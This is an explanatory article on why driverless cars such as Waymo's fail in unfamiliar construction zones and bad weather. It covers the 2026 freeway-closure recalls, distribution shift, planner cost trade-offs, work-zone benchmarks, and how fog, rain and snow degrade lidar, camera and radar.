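# Why self-driving cars still fail in unfamiliar construction zones, heavy rain and snow

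## What does it mean for a self-driving car to meet unfamiliar conditions?

A self-driving car uses sensors and software to do the driving that a person would otherwise do. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, had about 3,000 such cars in February 2026, and they drove more than four million miles a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). By August, its cars had driven more than 200 million miles in total, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

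Most driving is routine, but self-driving cars can struggle when a road crew closed a lane an hour ago, slush half covers a camera, or a street is flooded. Waymo recalled its driving software twice in 2026 over such conditions, once for closed freeway lanes (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026) and once for flooded roads (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, regulates vehicle safety in the United States. Engineers use the term "long tail" for the very many kinds of event that are each rare but together common. A fleet that drives four million miles a week will meet a once-in-a-million-miles event about four times a week.

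### Who is driving

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all of the driving, with no human expected to take over while it is on. Driver assistance steers and brakes under a human driver's constant supervision. The distinction comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. SAE's definition of an ADS is slightly wider than the one used here because it includes Level 3, where a person in the driver's seat must take over when the system signals them to. Driverless taxis are Level 4. Their passengers have no role in the driving, and the system must handle its own failures.

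SAE's definition of the driving task includes watching the road and responding to what is on it. A person supervising the software is therefore still doing some of the driving, even though the software may make every movement of the wheel. By that definition, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) is wrong to describe Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as performing 100% of the driving task while the driver monitors it. The distinction also affects how to interpret evidence, because when a supervised car gets through a confusing lane closure, the credit may belong to the person who was ready to grab the wheel.

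No company yet runs an ADS that can drive anywhere in any weather. Each system's maker approves it for certain roads, weather, speeds and times, which together are called its operational design domain (ODD). One of SAE International's examples is a system for freeways only, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. The edge of an ODD can be hard to place because rain can get heavier and dirt can cover lane markings during a trip. SAE leaves it to the ADS to determine when such a change is serious enough to stop normal driving. A company can also change the ODD, as Waymo did on the day of the flood.

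When a Level 4 car cannot continue, it must bring itself to a stable, stopped state called a minimal risk condition. It can do this by pulling onto the shoulder or by stopping in its lane. Despite the name, a car stopped in a live freeway lane in fog may meet this definition and still be a serious hazard.

### One decision, from sensor to steering

Suppose a driverless taxi is travelling at 30 miles an hour in the right-hand lane of a city street at dusk. A crew has closed that lane with a row of cones that slants left across the painted lane line. The first cone is 80 metres ahead, about six seconds away.

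A self-driving car's cameras capture colour and text, such as the orange of cones and the words on a sign. Lidar fires laser pulses and times their reflections to build a three-dimensional cloud of points, and it works in the dark. Radar does something similar with radio waves and measures speed as well as distance. Waymo describes radar as effective in rain, fog and snow. The company's sixth-generation cars also carry microphones to detect sirens, and Waymo (2026) says that lidar and radar compensate when bad weather limits the cameras. Tesla's robotaxis use cameras alone, on the theory that enough driving data makes up for the missing sensors.

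Next the car has to work out where it is by matching live sensor readings against a stored map, a step called localisation. To build the map, staff first drive sensor-equipped cars down every street. The map contains facts that the sensors may not catch in time. In an example from Waymo (2020), it records that cross traffic at an intersection has a stop sign, which helps the self-driving car recognise that a car approaching too fast to stop is a danger. Waymo calls the map a "prior", meaning a starting assumption that fresh evidence can overturn. At the cones, the map shows the right-hand lane as open. How the car responds depends on how much evidence it needs to overturn that assumption.

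Perception software groups the pixels and points into objects, assigns each one a class (cone, van, cyclist), and tracks it over time to get its speed. It also has to interpret a dozen cones together as a lane closure. Prediction estimates where other road users may go over the next several seconds, such as whether the van in the left lane will leave a gap. Planning picks a path and a speed, such as slowing down and merging behind the van. Control turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Waymo adds an independent check of each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. The cycle repeats many times a second.

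If the software finds no acceptable path, the car can request remote assistance, in which human staff advise a driverless vehicle from a distance. SAE distinguishes this from remote driving, in which a distant person steers and brakes. Its first example of remote assistance is an unannounced construction site, where the human draws a new path around the works. Waymo (2024) compares remote assistance to phoning a friend. About 70 of its remote staff were on duty at any time in February 2026, and the typical one-way delay was 150 milliseconds from American centres and 250 from those abroad.

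How much the cars rely on these remote workers is unknown. All seven companies that US Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to say how often their cars get remote help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo says its software can reject bad advice, but the senator's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. A more basic limit is that the car has to detect a problem before it calls for help, and mistaking a closed lane for an open one would not trigger a call.

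### When one network does several steps

The modular system described so far, with a separate program for each step, is weak at the handovers between programs. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that engineers may tune perception for detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and that each handover can lose information. If perception passes on only the positions of twelve cones, the planner receives no information about the "lane closed" sign that has fallen flat beside them.

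End-to-end systems address this by training the steps together. Training uses errors in the final driving decision to adjust every layer, back to those that process the raw images. In the extreme version, one network takes in pixels and outputs steering commands. Tesla moved in that direction in 2024, when version 12 of its software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network.

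Waymo's design sits in between. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, and a second, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, that interprets unusual scenes. In the company's example, the lane past a burning vehicle may be physically clear, but the car should turn around. Both components feed a decoder that predicts other road users' movements, draws the local map and generates the car's path. The parts are trained together, but the system still produces explicit objects and road features, which a separate layer can check. Guan and colleagues find that most modern "end-to-end" systems also keep a good deal of internal structure.

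Merging the steps may help in unfamiliar conditions. Nebot and Berrio Perez say that networks trained on millions of hours of driving can respond sensibly to construction zones and bad weather without being programmed to. They also say that a network that learns by copying human drivers can struggle where examples are sparse or absent, so developers add a second stage of trial-and-error training on rare and simulated events. Errors can also compound once the car strays from what human drivers did, because it reaches positions that seldom occur in their data. For example, few human drivers have left a record of how to get back out from two metres past the first cone.

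### Two ways for conditions to shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those it meets in use. If *x* is the system's input and *y* is the right response, p(*x*) describes how often each input occurs in the training data, and p(*y*|*x*) describes which response is right for a given input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines the main forms of shift by which of these two distributions changes.

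In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(*x*), changes, while the relationship between inputs and correct outputs, p(*y*|*x*), stays the same. A standard example, from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), is a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons. Snow on a camera lens causes the same kind of shift. It makes the picture pale and blurred, but the car should still brake for a pedestrian.

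In concept shift, p(*x*) stays the same and p(*y*|*x*) changes. For example, a car may have been right to stay on one side of a solid lane line for thousands of hours of driving, but when a construction crew sets out cones that route traffic across the line, the car should drive over it.

Concept shift is the harder of the two to handle. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of methods for estimating how common each class is in a dataset, explains that no learning system can be robust to arbitrary changes in the link between inputs and right answers, because those changes come from outside anything it learned. Taken at face value, that would mean self-driving cars could never learn to handle lane closures.

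A lane closure marked with cones is a concept shift if the input *x* is only the painted line, because the same line now calls for different driving. If *x* is the whole scene, including the visible cones and signs, the closure is just a rare input, because the rule "follow the cones" already applied. Which description fits depends on what the software has learned to use. The hard case is a change that nothing in view reveals, such as a street that became one-way this morning and has no new signs yet. The onboard software can't detect such a change by itself, so the information has to come from elsewhere.

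Snow is also a mixed case because snow on the lens changes only what the car observes, while snow on the road changes how the car moves. The same brake pressure then no longer stops the car in the same distance.

### How unfamiliar is unfamiliar?

Researchers call an input or situation out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is rare in, or absent from, the training data. This is different from being outside the car's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to drive in. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car developed for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the model may not have learned it if it appears in only a few training images. The model may also fail to learn a sign that the data covers well, if the settings that give the best overall score do worse on that sign. A company can therefore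 approve its cars for rain in good faith without knowing that the model hasn't learned to handle some uncommon kind of rain.

Conditions can also be more or less unfamiliar. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) offers a way to estimate the size of both shifts from samples of data, which treats unfamiliarity as a distance. Measuring that distance for a driverless car would require its training set, which nobody outside the company sees.

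Outsiders get only hints of what a car's training data contains. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025) reports tens of thousands of miles of driving in snow and more than 100 million fully autonomous miles, so the snow driving amounted to less than 0.1% of the larger figure. That ratio is only a loose guide to how much snow the system trained on, since engineers can give rare scenes extra weight in training or generate more of them in simulation. A commentator who calls a failure "out-of-distribution" is usually guessing from how rare the event is on the road.

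Brittleness is a system's sharp loss of performance under changes that a competent human driver would handle. A car that loses its lane in a light dusting of snow is brittle, but one that stops in a complete whiteout is not, because many human drivers would stop too.

Grounding means learning from and acting in the physical world through sensors, rather than learning only from text or simulation. Driverless cars are among the most grounded AI systems, and Waymo argues that there is no substitute for miles driven without a human at the wheel. It also reports that vision-language models, despite their general knowledge, lack the spatial awareness to drive on their own. But a system's driving experience comes from particular places, so one with years of practice on dry streets in Phoenix could be unreliable on slushy streets in Detroit.

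### Three kinds of failure

Hodge and colleagues divide the work of an autonomous system into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Failures can be sorted by which of the first three goes wrong, and an invented example of each shows how they differ.

- **The car does not sense the hazard.** Spray from a truck coats the cameras at night, and a black rubber mat on the wet road returns too little laser light to register. The car drives over it at full speed.
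- **The car senses the hazard but misreads it.** The cameras and lidar pick up a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole. The software classes him as a pedestrian waiting to cross, and the car rolls past.
- **The car reads the hazard correctly and chooses the wrong action.** The software identifies a fire hose lying across the street. The planner treats it as a low object that is safe to cross slowly, and the car drives over it while firefighters are using it.

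Most failures in the last stage, acting, are caused by errors in an earlier one. For example, a car that brakes for a red light but slides through it on ice has usually overestimated its grip on the road.

It matters which kind of failure occurred because each needs a different repair. A better sensor would not fix the fire hose failure, nor a better planner the rubber mat one. To someone watching from the pavement, though, all three kinds can look the same, because the car drives somewhere it shouldn't. Telling them apart requires the vehicle's internal records, and the more a single network does, the harder it may be to find the fault in those records. Even a company with full access may not name a single cause. In its filing with NHTSA on the closed freeway lanes, Waymo blamed wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the construction zone.

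## Why do driverless cars enter closed construction zones?

Waymo's cars drove into closed sections of freeway at least 24 times between April and November 2026. The company changed its software or operating rules three times in that period, but cars entered closed sections again after each change. Most of the public evidence about the causes comes from Waymo's recall filings to NHTSA, which give dates and brief descriptions but no sensor data.

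### Thirteen entries in the spring

The first recorded entry was in Phoenix, Arizona, on 11 April, and five more happened there on 19 April. Waymo told NHTSA that in all six cases the cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into a freeway work zone. The roadworks had been planned in advance. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had introduced measures that included "improved awareness and response to freeway closures".

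Despite those measures, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes closed for construction on 18 May. They drove through gaps between the cones that separated the closed lanes from the open ones. Waymo's committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again.

Passenger Elliot Slade described such a ride, also in May, in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. He saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance, then felt the car speed up. Police chased it until it left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. A passenger can't tell what the software had detected, but the acceleration suggests that it either hadn't recognised the work zone or had given it little weight.

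Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June and filed it on 17 June. It covered 3,871 vehicles, which was every car with the company's fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a driver. Waymo owns all the cars and could install new software without sending them to a garage. The company said the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. None of the 13 entries led to a collision or an injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

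The new software addressed both causes by recognizing freeway construction zones better and giving them higher priority relative to other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in a work zone, and respond better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned works in advance and to let remote staff do more to help a car that had already entered a zone. This last measure suggests that the company did not expect the software to prevent every entry.

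Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, according to its amended filing. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* puts the return in July, and Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported it as news on 29 July. The filing settles the starting date, since Waymo submitted it on 2 July and could hardly have been describing a return that started later that month. The press may have been reporting a wider return to service after the first trips in June.

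### Eleven more in the autumn

Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November Waymo made a change to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the company's new filing, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed.

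Wilkins calls the 6 November change a software update, while Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) describes it as a change to the operating domain (the ODD discussed in the previous section). If Infobae is right, Waymo was trying to keep its cars away from closures rather than improve how they handle them. That is a sensible precaution, but it works only if the company knows where the closed lanes are or the car recognises one when it gets there, and recognition was part of what had gone wrong.

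Press accounts differ on when three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the incident to 5 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on Tuesday 17 November, places it "last week", which fits 9 November better. There may have been two separate groups of three cars, or one group and a mistaken date. The date matters only for whether the Burlingame cars entered before or after Waymo's change, because the filing reports three cars entering closed lanes after the change in either case.

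In another incident, which Potter dates to 6 November, a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol officers who were running a "traffic break" on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, one or more patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them, often so that a crew can clear debris or a crash further on. According to Rivers, the Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get round. Potter describes footage in which an officer swerves in front of the car to make it slow down.

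California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, and noted that the latest incidents had come after earlier restrictions and corrections. The order became public on 17 November. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, its other freeway markets. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

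Waymo filed the new recall on 19 November. It covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, so Waymo evidently does not think its newer hardware solves the problem. On 30 November Rivers reported that the company was still working on a remedy, and for now it keeps the cars off freeways.

In reply to the DMV, Waymo stressed that the encounters on US 101 "did not involve any injuries or collisions". It reported none from the other autumn entries either. This is weak evidence that the entries were safe. If each entry carried the same independent chance of a collision, that chance could be as high as 12% and still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with 24 entries and no collisions. The entries also came in clusters, so they provide less evidence than 24 independent trials would.

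It is hard to judge whether the June software helped, because the new filing counts entries from 1 October and the public accounts of it do not cover the summer. Waymo was also expanding its freeway driving, which began in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix only in November 2025 and was extended to Miami in May and Austin in September, according to CBS News. With many more freeway miles, its cars could enter as many closed zones as before even if the software had improved. Outsiders could work out a failure rate only if Waymo published how many closures its cars met and how many they handled correctly.

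### Why a work zone is hard to read

Driverless cars can enter closed construction zones because their stored maps are out of date. A road crew can make a Waymo car's map wrong in an hour, but the car still starts with the assumption that the lane is open. The car needs more evidence to override that assumption when the assumption is stronger.

Suppose, for illustration, that one stretch of freeway lane in a thousand is closed on a given night, and that a cone is 20 times as likely to appear in a closed lane as in an open one, where it might have fallen off a truck. By Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence, one cone raises the probability of a closure from 0.1% to about 2%. If each cone counts as independent evidence, a second raises it to about 29% and a third to about 89%. A neural network doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but any system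 that has learned how rarely lanes are closed will tend to discount the first cone. The car may already be alongside the gap by the time the evidence is strong.

The cones are also far apart. The US federal *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* advises placing cones along a closed lane no farther apart, in feet, than twice the speed limit in miles an hour. At 65 miles an hour, the maximum spacing is 130 feet, or about 40 metres. To a system that searches for free space, a closed freeway lane looks like a good place to drive because it is wide, flat and has no traffic in it.

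Distance makes this worse. A lidar whose beams are a tenth of a degree apart places its points about 17 centimetres apart at a range of 100 metres, so only a handful land on a cone 70 centimetres tall. A car at 65 miles an hour covers those 100 metres in about three and a half seconds, and needs about 140 metres to stop at a rate passengers find comfortable. It can slow down or stay in its lane within 100 metres, but the software has to start acting while the closure is still only a few lidar points.

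Hogan remarks that Waymo's cars are good at not hitting things. That skill is of limited use here because cones mark a closure but block very little of the road, so a car can keep clear of every object and still drive between them. Waymo also independently checks each path against physical limits and traffic law, but a path between the cones passes both parts of the check if the software hasn't recognised the closure.

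Next, the car has to decide which markings to obey. Painted lines usually take priority over everything else on the road surface, but cones override them during roadworks. Crews may also paint temporary lines and leave the old ones visible underneath. This is the borderline concept shift described in the previous section, and the car can handle it only if its software uses information from the whole scene.

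Work zones are hard to interpret because the meaning of their familiar parts depends on how they are arranged. A row of cones along a lane line closes the lane beside it, but cones stacked on the back of a truck close nothing, and a single cone next to an open manhole means that drivers should steer round it. Even if zones differed in only ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a truck is present, whether the old lines show or whether a worker is holding a sign, there would be 1,024 possible layouts. A fleet can record thousands of work zones and still meet a combination it has never recorded. Infobae lists displaced cones and temporary barriers among the things that sensors must recognise and software must interpret in context.

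A Waymo car in Denver mistook a displaced road-closure sign for the edge of the road, a city transportation official told a council committee, according to Denver7, a local television station. The incident appears to be the one in which a car drove into a farmers' market, so there may have been no road works. The car's sensors had detected the sign, and the software's interpretation was plausible because barriers often stand at the edge of a road, but the software missed that the sign closed the road behind it. The official added that Waymo has since adjusted its "closure timing". That sounds like a change to the hours when the company's system treats the street as closed, which would keep cars away from the market without improving how they interpret displaced signs.

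Workers also give instructions that no map can store. A flagger may wave one car through and stop the next, and a police officer's hand signal overrides a green light. According to Infobae, unions and road workers' associations have warned that crews normally protect themselves by making eye contact with drivers, which they can't do when the driver's seat is empty. Waymo filed a separate recall in November over manual traffic control at intersections. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to *stay* stopped for hand signals. If so, the software recognized the gesture correctly but stopped following it too soon. Human drivers assume that an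 officer who disappears behind a bus is still directing traffic. On 6 November, Waymo finished updating its cars to fix the fault.

In some work zones, the road surface is the hazard. The Denver official also said that Waymo cars had driven into active paving operations, including wet asphalt. Fresh asphalt is smooth, dark and level, much like the finished road, so the cameras and lidar may both register a drivable lane. The workers, rollers and cones around it are better clues than the surface. In August 2025, a driverless taxi run by Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, reportedly fell into a construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger inside. Pits are hard to detect for a different reason. Most perception software is built to detect things that stick up from the road, and a hole shows up mainly as missing or unexpectedly distant laser returns. Without the car's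 records, nobody outside the company can tell whether its sensors missed the pit, its software misread the barriers around it, or its planner chose a bad path, and the causes of the reported Denver paving incidents are similarly unclear.

### Two causes, one wrong turn

Waymo's two stated causes for the Bay Area entries match two of the kinds of failure in the previous section. Failing to recognise the construction zone is a misreading, or a failure to sense if the sensors never picked up the cones. Giving too much weight to other freeway hazards is a wrong choice of action. Waymo joined the two causes with "and/or", and they are hard to separate for a technical reason.

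Many planners choose between paths by giving each one a cost and taking the cheapest. Suppose a car in the open lane comes up behind a vehicle that is braking hard, and there is room to swerve between the cones. Let *H* be the cost of staying in the lane, *C* the cost of entering a closed lane, and *p* the software's estimate of the probability that the lane beside it is closed. The swerve then has an expected cost of *p* × *C*, and the car takes it whenever

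*p* × *C* < *H*.

Suppose *H* is 10 and *C* should be 100. If the software mistakes the cones for stray ones and sets *p* at 0.05, the penalty for swerving is only 5, which is less than *H*, so the car enters the closed lane. This is a recognition failure. If the software is certain of the closure, so that *p* is 1, but its developers or its training have set *C* at 8, the penalty is 8 and the car enters because of a ranking failure. If *p* is 0.5 and *C* is 15, the penalty is 7.5 and the car also enters. Correcting either number alone would have kept it out, so it is fair to blame both failures.

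The numbers in this example are made up, and Waymo has not published how its planner weighs a closed lane. Much of its system learns from data how to weigh options, so there may be no single setting for *C*. But the example helps to explain the June remedy. Better recognition raises *p* when a lane really is closed, and a higher priority for construction zones raises *C*. Slowing down when the car might be in a work zone helps when *p* is too low to justify avoiding the lane but high enough to worry about, because a slower car has time to detect a few more cones before it has to commit to the lane.

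Raising *C* too far may make a car brake hard in fast traffic because of one stray cone, or refuse to cross a line of cones when an officer waves it across. Waymo's software was avoiding something else when it entered those lanes, and a closed lane with nobody in it is sometimes the safest place to go. The right ranking therefore depends on whether workers are in the lane, which the car may be unable to detect until it is already there.

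### Testing recognition and planning separately

Academic researchers can separate the two problems more cleanly than a recall filing does, because they control what each program receives.

Ghosh and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built ROADWork, a public collection of thousands of images of work zones in American cities. The images are labelled with objects such as cones, barriers, workers and signs, and the collection also includes written descriptions of the scenes and the paths a vehicle can take through them. When the team first released it in 2024, general-purpose vision models trained on huge numbers of ordinary images did poorly on it. They missed much of the equipment in work zones, even though some could search a picture for any object a user named. Models that write descriptions of images also struggled to explain what was happening in the scenes.

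Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, improved the results substantially. The models were evidently capable of recognising work zones but had lacked suitable examples. This is somewhat encouraging for Waymo, whose fleet can collect far more examples of work zones than a university can. But ROADWork tested general-purpose models that are now old, and none of them was a commercial driving system. It also doesn't show how well a fine-tuned model handles kinds of layout that are missing from its new examples.

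*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten et al., 2024) introduces interPlan, a test of planning based on nuPlan. nuPlan is a widely used benchmark that replays recorded city traffic in simulation and lets a planner drive one of the cars. Most of its scenes are routine. interPlan alters some of them, for example by adding a construction zone or a crash site that blocks the way. The test is closed-loop, meaning that the planner's actions change what it meets next, so a planner that stops too close to the cones has to find its way out from there.

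Neither the planners with hand-written rules nor those that had learned from data could drive safely through the altered scenes. Because nuPlan gives every planner the correct positions of the surrounding objects, the planners must have failed at deciding how to respond to those objects. This is relevant to the recall because it shows that perfect detection of every cone would not be enough. These were research planners from 2024, with none of Waymo's resources, so we can infer little from their failures about how often a 2026 robotaxi would fail. The best performer in the study combined a language model, which chose the manoeuvre, with a rule-based planner that carried it out. The later section on reasoning models covers that approach.

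### How novel were these closures?

Road works are among the most common disruptions on any road network, so in one sense novelty doesn't explain these failures. SAE International's standard accounts for road works, and the Phoenix closures were planned. Ramp-closure signs are standard equipment, and their meaning is plain enough that a driver who had never seen a particular ramp closed would still know what to do.

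However, a scene that is common on the road can still be out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is rare in the training data. Waymo had been running its freeway service for only about five months when its cars entered the closed zones in Phoenix. City streets have plenty of construction zones, but traffic there is slower, and the zones look different, with cones closer together. Freeway closures may well have been rare in Waymo's data relative to other scenes, though only the company can check.

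Fifteen of the 24 entries happened on three days, with five cars in Phoenix on 19 April, seven in the Bay Area on 18 May and three on 9 November. Crews close freeway lanes in large metropolitan areas all the time, so software that was bad at closures in general should have produced entries more evenly spread over time. The clusters suggest that the cars handle most closures but fail at a few particular layouts, where cars running the same software tend to repeat the same mistake until somebody notices. "Novel" would then describe those layouts rather than road works in general. This is a guess, since the filings do not give the number of different closures the cars entered.

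The ranking fault is less clearly a problem of unfamiliarity. A car can recognise a closure and still enter it because its software ranks a braking vehicle as the greater danger, even when nothing in the scene is unfamiliar. Training on more pictures of cones would not change this. Developers have to correct the ranking, either directly or with training examples in which the car must weigh a closure against another hazard. Such examples are probably rare because they require two uncommon events at once, so a bad ranking may itself result from too little data.

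The split of the 24 entries between the two faults is only partly known. Waymo attributed the six in Phoenix to a failure to recognise signs. For the seven in the Bay Area, it named both recognition and ranking without choosing between them. For the eleven in the autumn, the filing that Wilkins quotes refers to "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which could mean either fault or both. Only the Phoenix entries have been attributed to a single fault, and no entry has been shown to result from ranking alone. The repeated mention of both faults suggests that fixing recognition alone would not address all of the entries.

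The traffic break on Interstate 280 is the best candidate for a truly unfamiliar event. It involves no cones or signs, only patrol cars moving in an unusual way. Hogan recalls being confused by the first one he met after moving to California, because he had never heard of a traffic break. He saw police cars swerving with their lights on, so he slowed down and stayed behind them. The Waymo car was in much the same position but tried to overtake. Unfamiliarity can explain why its software might not have recognized what the officers were doing, but Hogan didn't recognize it either and still responded safely.

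## What do rain, fog and snow do to the sensors?

Bad weather can cause problems before a self-driving car begins to interpret a scene, because water and ice change what its sensors measure. In construction zones, the difficulty usually comes later, when the car has to interpret a row of cones or decide how to respond to it. Weather affects each type of sensor differently, which is a large part of the argument for fitting a car with several types.

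### Lidar

Water droplets in the air absorb some of a lidar's near-infrared light and scatter much more of it out of the beam. Engineers combine the two losses in one number, the attenuation coefficient α. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, build on a model from Rasshofer, Spies and Spies (2011), in *Influences of weather phenomena on automotive laser radar systems*. In that model, the power *P* that comes back from a solid object at range *R* follows

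*P* ∝ exp(−2α*R*) / *R*²

The *R*² term accounts for the light spreading out, which also happens in clear air. The exponential accounts for the fog, and it contains a 2 because the light crosses the fog twice.

Visibility is the distance at which a black object's contrast with the bright background falls to a small threshold, often set at 2%. Contrast fades as exp(−α*d*) over a distance *d*, so if the visibility is 100 metres, α is about 0.039 per metre. For a target 50 metres away, exp(−2 × 0.039 × 50) is about 0.02, so the fog lets through only 2% of the light over the round trip. (Hahner and colleagues use an α of 0.03 for the same visibility, which corresponds to a 5% threshold and leaves 5% of the light.) Moving the target from 25 to 50 metres cuts the echo to a quarter in clear air, but to about a twenty-eighth in this fog.

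Droplets cause false returns when they scatter a lidar's light straight back. A lidar usually reports the strongest echo from each pulse. Fog sends back a faint echo from all along the beam, and this echo peaks close to the car, where the light has lost little power. If a solid object's echo is weaker than that peak, the lidar reports a point hanging in the air instead of the object. Hahner and colleagues calculate that the echo from thick fog can be stronger than the echo from an object 30 metres away. In their road data, false points were rare where a hillside stood beside the road and common where there was open space behind a guardrail. Some lidars can report the last echo as well as the strongest, which reduces the false points but doesn't eliminate them.

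Snowflakes are large enough to appear as separate points in a lidar scan. In scans from Michigan's Upper Peninsula, flakes made up 9% of the points on average and 28% at worst, according to Yang and Bos (2026) in *Beyond the Snowflakes*. Software can filter out points that are isolated and dim, but a distant traffic cone also appears as only a few points, so an aggressive filter may remove it too.

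Standing water leaves gaps in lidar data. A pulse that hits a puddle at a shallow angle bounces away from the car as if off a mirror, so the lidar records nothing there and the puddle can look like a pit.

### Cameras

Daytime fog affects cameras less than lidar because the light a camera records from an object crosses the fog once rather than twice. In the example above, an object 50 metres away keeps about 14% of its contrast, while the lidar gets back 2% of its light. The camera's advantage shrinks at night because light from the car's headlights has to cross the fog twice, and much of it scatters back into the lens.

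A raindrop on the lens is too close to be in focus, so it blurs one patch of the image and bends light from elsewhere into that patch. The damage is usually uneven, so part of the picture may be useless while the rest is clear. Snow or mud can cover the lens completely. The wipers clear the glass in front of a camera behind the windscreen, but cameras elsewhere on the car need their own means of cleaning. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), a survey, also lists iced glass, reflections and moving wipers among the conditions that driving datasets record.

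At night, wet asphalt reflects headlights and traffic signals as long bright streaks that can hide lane markings or look like extra lights. Spray from a truck forms a small moving cloud that hides the vehicle a car most needs to detect, and it leaves dirt on the lens.

### Radar

Car radar uses waves about four millimetres long, thousands of times longer than a lidar's. Fog droplets are much smaller than the radar waves and barely disturb them. Large raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength, so very heavy rain weakens the signal, but far less than fog weakens a lidar's.

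Radar's long wavelength makes it harder to get a sharp picture. The radar used in *K-Radar* (Paek, Kong and Wijaya, 2022) separates directions about one degree apart, which at 100 metres is 1.7 metres, nearly the width of a car. A pedestrian beside a parked van may therefore merge with it in the radar data. One of the lidars in the same study resolved about 30 centimetres at 100 metres.

Radar also picks up unwanted echoes, called clutter. Metal reflects radio waves strongly, so a guardrail or a manhole cover can produce a bright echo, and waves that bounce off several surfaces make objects appear where there are none. Older car radars didn't measure height, so a bridge over the road was hard to distinguish from a stopped truck. Newer "4D" radars measure height as well as distance, direction and speed. When Paek and colleagues gave their detector height information, its score rose from 40.1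 to 47.4 out of 100.

### Clear-weather training on foggy roads

That score is average precision, the usual measure in this field. It is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects and raises fewer false alarms, up to a perfect 100. Scores from different datasets are not comparable, because the datasets differ in their scenes and in how closely a predicted box must match the real one.

For *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019), Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues drove 10,000 kilometres in Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland to collect bad-weather data. They trained detectors only on the clear-weather recordings and tested them in all conditions. They defined "dense" fog as visibility below 100 metres. The table gives the detectors' scores for the cars that were easiest to detect.

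| Detector | Clear | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 85.4 | 87.9 | 84.3 |
| Lidar only | 73.5 | 29.0 | 67.5 |
| Radar only | 10.3 | 16.3 | 12.9 |
| All sensors, simple fusion | 87.7 | 74.1 | 85.5 |
| All sensors, weighted by information content | 89.8 | 87.7 | 89.0 |

Fog can't have improved the camera's view. The scenes differed between weather conditions, and the foggy ones were probably easier, with fewer cars hidden behind others, so the lidar's 44-point fall may understate the harm. The task also favoured cameras, because the detectors had to draw a box around each car in the image but not work out its distance. The radar scored low partly because the one used could report at most 100 targets at a time.

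In dense fog (fourth row), a detector using only camera images scored 87.9. A detector that received the same images plus lidar, radar and infrared camera data scored 74.1, so it had the information but used it badly. It had learned in clear weather that an object in one sensor's data also appears in the others', but that pattern does not hold in fog.

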